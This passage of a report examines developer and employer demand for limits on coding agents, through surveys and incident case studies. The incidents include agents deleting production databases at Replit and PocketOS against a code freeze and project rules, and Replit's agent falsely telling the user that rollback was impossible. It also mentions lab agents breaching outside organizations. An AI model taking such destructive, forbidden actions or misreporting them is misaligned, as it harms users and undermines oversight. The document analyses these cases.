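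Most of the people screened out were excluded for finishing too quickly, and some of them may have been honest respondents. The time limit removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results were in the same direction in both groups. The sample doesn't represent developers in general. Everyone volunteered and was using agents at the time, so it leaves out people who had tried them and given up. About 64% lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

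### Differences between developers and between tasks

Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. The share who gave a 4 or 5 was 53% for testing, 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. Differences between developers still explained more of the variation in ratings (27.6%) than differences between activities did (2.1%).

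The remaining 70.3% includes personal habits that don't show up in averages. Suppose one developer supervises tests closely but lets the agent write documentation on its own, and her colleague does the reverse. The developers have the same average, as do the activities, so all of the variation ends up in the remainder.

For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models then sorted 1,535 answers from 448 developers by the most autonomy each answer allowed, and two researchers who rechecked a sample largely agreed with the models' sorting. In 74% of the answers, developers wanted at least to sign off on AI's work before it took effect. In 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they accepted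 full automation.

Asking people what they don't want AI to handle invites them to name limits, and the researchers counted ambiguous answers at the lower level of autonomy. Only about 8% of answers were ambiguous, so even if they were counted at the higher level, at least two-thirds of all answers would still fall at or below required sign-off. Sign-off can mean merging a pull request or approving a command, so the result is evidence that developers want to control results, but not that they want permission prompts.

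The answers are also older than the paper. Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 developers and had 860 usable responses before dropping those with too little text. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers, who were also recruited by emailing 8,000. This is almost certainly the same survey, in which case the developers answered before most of the growth in coding agents.

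As in the other study, the Microsoft developers were more willing to hand over testing than planning, and stable differences between individuals mattered much more than the type of task. Developers with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, while years of programming made no clear difference. A single autonomy setting is therefore unlikely to suit most users, even if it matches the average developer's preference.

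### Reviewing code and approving actions

Developers who check an agent's code may pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

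The two checks require different skills. A developer can study finished code and return to it later, but she has to predict an action's effect in the middle of a task before approving it. That effect may not show up in the code. While looking for the shipping bug, the agent could read the password to the shop's payment system and still produce a correct fix. But developers who read the line-by-line code changes were also less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands.

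Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers skip approvals because they rely on other protections, such as a sandbox. Developers who granted more autonomy generally approved more actions without close review, but they did not use more safeguards. The researchers tested 110 combinations of activity and safeguard on a small sample, so they could have missed a modest link. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action, which is hard to reconcile with the bounded reading.

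In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people make these decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. But 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. More than 80% were more willing to grant a permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly limited access.

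### When developers step in

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They mostly intervened to correct its direction:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
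| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These figures may reflect how often agents waste work or cause damage rather than how much developers care about each. An agent might misread a request every day but attempt something destructive once a month. When the researchers asked where agents should stop and check in, more developers chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) than ambiguous instructions (57%).

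A better agent would misunderstand fewer requests, so developers should need less of this supervision, as the output reading predicts. But unrequested changes are partly a problem of how the agent is limited, and ordinary permissions don't solve that problem. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked an agent to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed because it had access to the whole workspace.

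Some developers prevent this by handing over less at a time. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. Two of the 13 had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine worked in their own area of expertise and reviewed every change. No survey respondent described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work, even though the researchers had sought out likely enthusiasts.

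People are probably more careful when a researcher is watching. The developers' caution also depended on what they thought agents could do. Twenty-eight survey respondents found agents suitable for following well-defined plans and two did not, while three found them suitable for complex tasks and 16 did not. Today's agents are much stronger than those of autumn 2025, so many of these developers may have loosened their control since.

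Developers don't necessarily want to be consulted at every step. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in, a design that began with a small survey of 21 experienced agent users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper concludes that the same person may want strict oversight of some files and light oversight of others, and may change her mind as she gains or loses trust in the agent.

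### Reliable, observable, bounded and reversible

Wu and colleagues also asked developers, in an open question, what would make them willing to grant agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 answers into four categories and took three of the category names from a respondent who wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible". In a separate question, which 97 people answered, they asked for the one thing respondents would fix or add.

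| Category | What developers asked for | Autonomy question | One improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Correct work that fits the project, with the agent checking itself | 66% | 60% |
| Observable | A record of what the agent does and why, and questions instead of guesses | 35% | 13% |
| Bounded | Adjustable permissions, approval points and protection for sensitive data | 34% | 11% |
| Reversible | Rollback, checkpoints and sandboxes that limit or undo damage | 19% | 8% |

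At the online shop, an observable agent might log every file it opened while looking for the shipping bug. A bounded agent could edit the shipping function but not read customer records. With a reversible agent, the developer could restore the shop's files and database after a bad change.

Fifty-nine percent of those who answered asked for at least one of these three kinds of control. One respondent wanted to decide what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action", which is close to a definition of bounded delegation. At least a quarter must have asked for both reliability and some form of control. The 41% who asked for none of the three kinds of control might be satisfied with a more reliable agent.

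Answers also depended on how the question was worded. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for a single improvement. Reliability came up about equally often both times. Some of this difference comes from asking for one change instead of several, but it suggests that limits are not most developers' top priority. They seem to see limits more as a condition for giving agents more freedom. Someone who cares only about output could also want rollback before giving an agent more freedom, because it makes mistakes easier to undo.

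### Asking for limits and switching them off

Developers who say they want limits often give them up in practice. In the same survey, half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them. Yet participants then explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

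One explanation is that people like the idea of control but won't spend time on it. Another is that the controls are badly designed. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that they worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". The researchers warn vendors not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

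Approval rates can be a misleading measure of how much oversight users want. In a test with simulated users, Shukla and colleagues had Hedwig treat an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approved well over 90% of permission prompts, so the average user would count as wanting less oversight under that rule, even though she may only want fewer prompts.

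The design explanation has some support, because many developers ask for controls that would take less of their attention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56% wanted finer control over permissions and 58% wanted lasting records of what the agent had done. But developers may not always read those records, since 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing the agent's displayed reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

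Vendors could test the two explanations by giving users the limits they ask for and checking their settings a few months later. If most people set detailed permissions and keep them, the old controls were the problem. If most never set them, or remove them the first time they block a task, users didn't want the limits much. Vendors could also show a random group of users far fewer approval prompts and plant a fake dangerous request among them. If that group caught the fake request much more often than other users did, the number of prompts would explain much of the careless approval.

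Neither test would distinguish the bounded reading from the output reading unless the limits had a drawback, such as a slower agent or a higher bill. If users accepted that drawback even on work where mistakes were easy to fix, it would show that they value control for its own sake.

### Developers use agents, but employers buy them

Developers and their employers may want different limits. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers were less willing to let AI make decisions in tasks they identified with, and one wanted to keep writing code because it was enjoyable and challenging. Employers have little reason to pay for that. They do have reason to worry about leaked data, but they also set the deadlines. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, one interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it without reading any of it.

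Open-source maintainers are a third group, who receive code from agents they didn't choose or buy. They gain nothing from the time a contributor saves, but they have to deal with the mistakes. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined the AI policies of 118 open-source projects and found that 74% required human oversight of contributions. The maintainers of uv, a tool for Python programmers, don't allow autonomous agents at all.

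The best recent evidence on employers is indirect. LeadDev surveyed 600 engineering leaders for its *Engineering Leadership Report 2026*, and 54% said their organizations had adopted AI coding tools widely or completely. Developer productivity was the top AI priority for 55%. Automating workflows came next at 19%, and no other option, including governance, security and safety, got more than 8%. But 73% worried about the code's maintainability and 71% about the quality of AI's output. These results seem to fit the output reading best, in which buyers want more software and care about control because bad code is expensive.

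Many of these employers also couldn't say whether their controls were worth the effort, because only 21% measured how long staff spent reviewing and correcting AI-written code. The respondents ranged from software engineers to chief technology officers, so many of them don't decide what their employers buy.

*GenAI in SDLC*, a November 2025 survey by the consulting firm BCG, covered roughly 500 technology chiefs, who are closer to the actual buyers. They ranked performance first when choosing coding tools, followed by security and developer experience. IT or security approval was the slowest part of adoption for 27% of them. These companies accepted a delay for the sake of control, although such approvals often concern the vendor and its data handling rather than the agent's freedom to act.

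Surveys that ask about autonomy directly are not specific to coding. In Gartner's *Survey Finds Just 15% of IT Application Leaders Are Considering, Piloting* (2025), only 15% of the 360 leaders surveyed in May and June 2025 were considering, testing or using fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight. CIO Dive reported that about 75% were piloting or deploying some kind of agent. These results fit the bounded reading, but they are more than a year old. Also, only 13% of the leaders thought they had the right governance for agents, so some of the others may have been waiting until they did.

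There are also signs of demand for much more autonomy. An analyst at the research firm Gartner said in *Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls* (2026) that chief executives saw "autonomous business", in which software agents make decisions and act, as an immediate goal. This is the analyst's description, and the 80% refers only to expected changes in how companies operate. Gartner's *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026) warned vendors that buyers who had expected to cut staff were now taking account of the human oversight agents still need. Such buyers may see oversight mainly as a cost, even if the employees who do it consider it necessary.

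There seems to be no public 2026 survey of employers on how much freedom they allow coding agents and what they would give up to limit it. The permissions that administrators enforce would be better evidence of what buyers want than their developers' answers.

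## Damage done by coding agents and how buyers responded

A company that has lost data or sales because of a coding agent has to decide whether to keep using it and on what terms. That decision is better evidence of demand than a survey answer because the company has seen the damage a mistake can do. Three cases are documented well enough to trace from the original task to the changes that followed, although Amazon disputes much of the press reporting on one of them.

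### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells a coding agent together with hosting for the software it builds. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, about nine days into his 12-day experiment with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. He had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reported.

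Both limits were only instructions, and nothing technical enforced the freeze. The agent was supposed to be doing development work, but it could write to the live database. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). This false answer is a reason to doubt the agent's claim, in widely shared screenshots, that it had panicked. When a language model explains an earlier action, it is generating more text, which may have little to do with what caused the action.

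Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Over a weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from production databases. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

Lemkin wrote, "I will never trust Replit again," in a post that NDTV reproduced. He also asked how anyone could use the product for live systems, according to The Stack. Of the three cases, this comes closest to a customer giving up an agent. But he wrote the post on 18 July, two days before Masad announced the changes, so it shows his first reaction and not necessarily what he decided later.

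### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon is both a buyer and a seller of coding agents, because its engineers use Kiro, an agent it also sells. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in early 2026 that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. One, in December 2025, reportedly involved Kiro and lasted 13 hours.

In its reply, Amazon confirmed a "brief" interruption in December but said it affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The company said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false. Amazon didn't say what task Kiro was working on or what the agent did.

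The two accounts of the cause, that the agent did it and that its permissions were wrong, can both be true, because an agent can do this kind of damage only if someone has given it the necessary permissions. Amazon is right that the same error could occur with any developer tool or with manual work, but that leaves open whether a person with the same permissions would have been as likely to make it. Amazon also had reasons to play down Kiro's part. It sells the tool, and it had set a goal that 80% of its developers use it every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

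Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" and named one, mandatory peer review for production access. A second person now has to approve access to live systems before the work starts, but the rule doesn't require anyone to approve each command.

### Amazon's retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site then had a run of outages in March 2026. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details* reports figures from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders as a result. According to the documents, Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was one of the causes. On 5 March Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in another failure, after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

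The Financial Times reported that Amazon would then require a senior engineer to sign off on all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

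The documents seen by Business Insider describe a different rule, under which two people had to review every change to about 335 critical retail systems for 90 days. Engineers also had to use a documentation and approval tool and an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the retail systems include those for ordering and payments.

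This rule is compatible with Amazon's denial because it added approvals for changes to the most important systems whether or not AI had helped write them, rather than specifically for AI users. AI was probably still part of the reason for it. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*, reports that a document for the meeting on the outages at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that this was removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. The two-reviewer rule is therefore reasonably well supported, but the senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes remains unconfirmed.

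Even Amazon's two-reviewer rule was not clearly a response to AI. Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders in the 5 March outage as in the one linked to Q, and the 5 March outage reportedly happened because someone skipped an existing approval process. Amazon would have had good reason to tighten approvals even if none of its engineers had used AI.

Treadwell called the rules "temporary safety practices" that would introduce "controlled friction". For the longer term, he planned "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning fixed rules and checks by AI. Amazon seems to have used human approval as a stopgap while it built automated checks. The 90 days ran out in June, and Amazon doesn't seem to have announced an extension.

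Amazon continued to promote AI to its software engineers. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) urged all of them to work AI into their daily practice as soon as possible. The memo also warns that token use, tool adoption and the number of code changes could do harm if managers turned them into targets. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes* (Bishop, 2026) describes the new guidelines as putting results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. An employer that judges engineers by results rather than by their tools is close to the buyer that the output reading describes, though the memo doesn't present the change as a response to the outages.

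### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, and the volume turned out to hold the live data. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* summarizes the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who said the deletion took nine seconds.

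The agent had far more access than the task required. It used an access key from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave control over everything in the company's Railway account. PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested, but like Lemkin's code freeze, these were instructions to the agent and not technical limits. Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours so customers could restore them, but it immediately erased volumes deleted through its API, the interface that programs use.

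Crane complained that there was no confirmation step, such as typing "DELETE". Such a step would have helped only if a person had to complete it, since an agent can type the word too. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access, so the agent would have had to ask for permission first.

On Saturday morning, car-rental customers arrived at lots that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had a full backup, but it was three months old, so the company and its clients began rebuilding reservations from payment logs, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, though it later restored everything.

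Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the incident as the reason. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups and will reconsider how customers create access keys. The company already offered keys limited to a single project, but concedes that the process didn't make clear which kind to choose.

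PocketOS's use of such a powerful key is poor evidence that it wanted an unrestricted agent. Crane said he would never have stored the key if he had known what it could do, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. Leib's (2026) *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* reports that he was still "bullish" on the technology a few days later. He seems to have wanted to keep the agent but remove its access to the key, although this is based on his statements, not on a record of the permissions he later set.

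Some other Railway customers reacted in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum. One had added a second set of backups after reading Crane's post, and another wanted keys with narrower permissions. A third thought people would be fine as long as they didn't leave a key to their live systems in a random file. These are anecdotes, but none of the three proposed giving up agents.

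### Which responses were common, and which lasted

The responses fall into four groups:

| Response | Replit | Amazon | PocketOS and its host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using agents | Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again | No | No |
| Require more human approval | Optional planning-only mode | Peer review for production access; two reviewers for critical systems for 90 days | None reported |
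| Narrow the agent's access | Separate development and production databases | Not specified | Crane regretted storing the key; Railway promised to make permissions clearer |
| Make mistakes reversible | Better rollback | Not specified | 48-hour delay for deletions through the API |

After both database deletions, the companies involved mainly narrowed access and made mistakes easier to undo. Only Amazon is known to have required human approval, and it applied the strictest version of that rule only to its most important systems, for 90 days.

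The changes at Replit and Railway are the most likely to last, because they are built into the products and don't depend on users remembering them. Amazon announced no end date for peer review of production access. But the general trend in 2026 was toward fewer mandatory approvals. In the same month that Amazon introduced its two-reviewer rule, GitHub let administrators turn off the approval previously required for Copilot's workflows.

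But vendors made most of these changes for all customers at once. PocketOS did not have to choose the 48-hour delay, so the delay shows what Railway thought its customers would want, or feared they would say if it did nothing. Railway also has a product to promote. Its post recommends its own agent, which holds destructive operations for the user to review.

Amazon is the only clear case of an employer that imposed limits on its own staff after coding agents caused damage. OpenAI's ban on Full Access for its employees is stricter, but the company presented it as part of its normal security setup rather than a response to a loss. No public 2026 survey seems to have asked security or engineering leaders whether they had removed an agent's permissions after an incident and not restored them.

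### When a limit is worth its cost

Buyers responded about as one would expect if they cared only about output. Suppose the online shop would lose $200,000 if an agent deleted its live database, and the chance of this is 1% a year, so the expected loss is $2,000 a year. A two-day delay on deletions costs the shop almost nothing and prevents most of that loss. Having a second developer spend 15 minutes checking each of the shop's 200 monthly pull requests would take 600 hours a year, or $60,000 at $100 an hour. If preventing a deletion were the only benefit, the checks would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing the database were above 30%.

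The shop's owner would therefore accept the delay and refuse the extra review, whatever she thinks of AI autonomy. The delay also reduces the remaining risk, which further weakens the case for review. Amazon can lose millions of orders in an afternoon, so even a slight reduction in risk can justify a second reviewer on its most important systems. It had much less reason to require one on every system, and the reported rule covered only those 335 systems.

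A buyer who values control for its own sake would also want deletions to be reversible and access keys to be limited in scope, so these changes do little to distinguish the bounded reading from the output reading. They do count against the open-ended reading, under which a buyer might well accept an undo period for now but would be unlikely to respond to damage by taking permissions away permanently. There is little evidence on whether buyers made such permanent cuts, because nobody has reported what permissions Lemkin, Crane or Amazon's engineers gave their agents six months later.

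### The laboratories' own incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more alarming incidents between July and September 2026, but most arose in their own testing or training. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations in misconfigured tests, and in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. No customer had chosen the permissions in these cases, so the incidents are evidence about demand only if customers changed what they bought or allowed afterwards. Anthropic's run-rate revenue kept rising through October, so customers didn't leave it in large numbers. They may have tightened permissions while spending more, but no vendor seems to have published figures that would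 show this. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default permissions in August and September, but it had announced auto mode in March, before any of these disclosures. The incidents could still affect demand later if they lead employers to doubt whether a vendor's own limits are enough.

### Does continued growth show indifference?

Cursor's revenue appears to have doubled between February and June 2026, a period that includes the PocketOS deletion, which millions of people read about. One could argue that buyers don't care much about the risk, since surely some customers would have left if they had been seriously worried.

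Some customers who suffered damage probably did leave, but too few to notice in the total. Suppose an agent has 100,000 customers, one in a thousand suffers serious damage in a year, and all 100 of those leave. If the agent would otherwise have grown to 200,000 customers, it will still reach 199,900. Growth mostly reflects people who have never had an accident, so it would look almost the same whether the people who had one were indifferent or furious.

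Other evidence for indifference is stronger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents were less careful about approvals than those who did not. The users who lost their home folders in July 2026 were still running Codex with Full Access three months after the PocketOS story. Some of these people must have known that agents sometimes delete data.

The opposing view is that buyers kept the agents and tightened access. Amazon did both, at least for a time. Crane remained enthusiastic about agents but regretted the key, and a Railway customer who had lost nothing added backups. None of these buyers responded by giving up agents or going back to approving every action. Developers rarely have a reason to let an agent delete a live database, so they can remove that power and still use the agent for nearly everything they use it for now.

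This view explains how companies reacted to an accident more convincingly than indifference does, but it rests on very few cases. Those cases are also a skewed sample. They became known because Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses, while a company that quietly stopped using agents, or carried on as before, would have no reason to tell anyone. Both men also got their data back, and a company that lost its records for good might have reacted more strongly.
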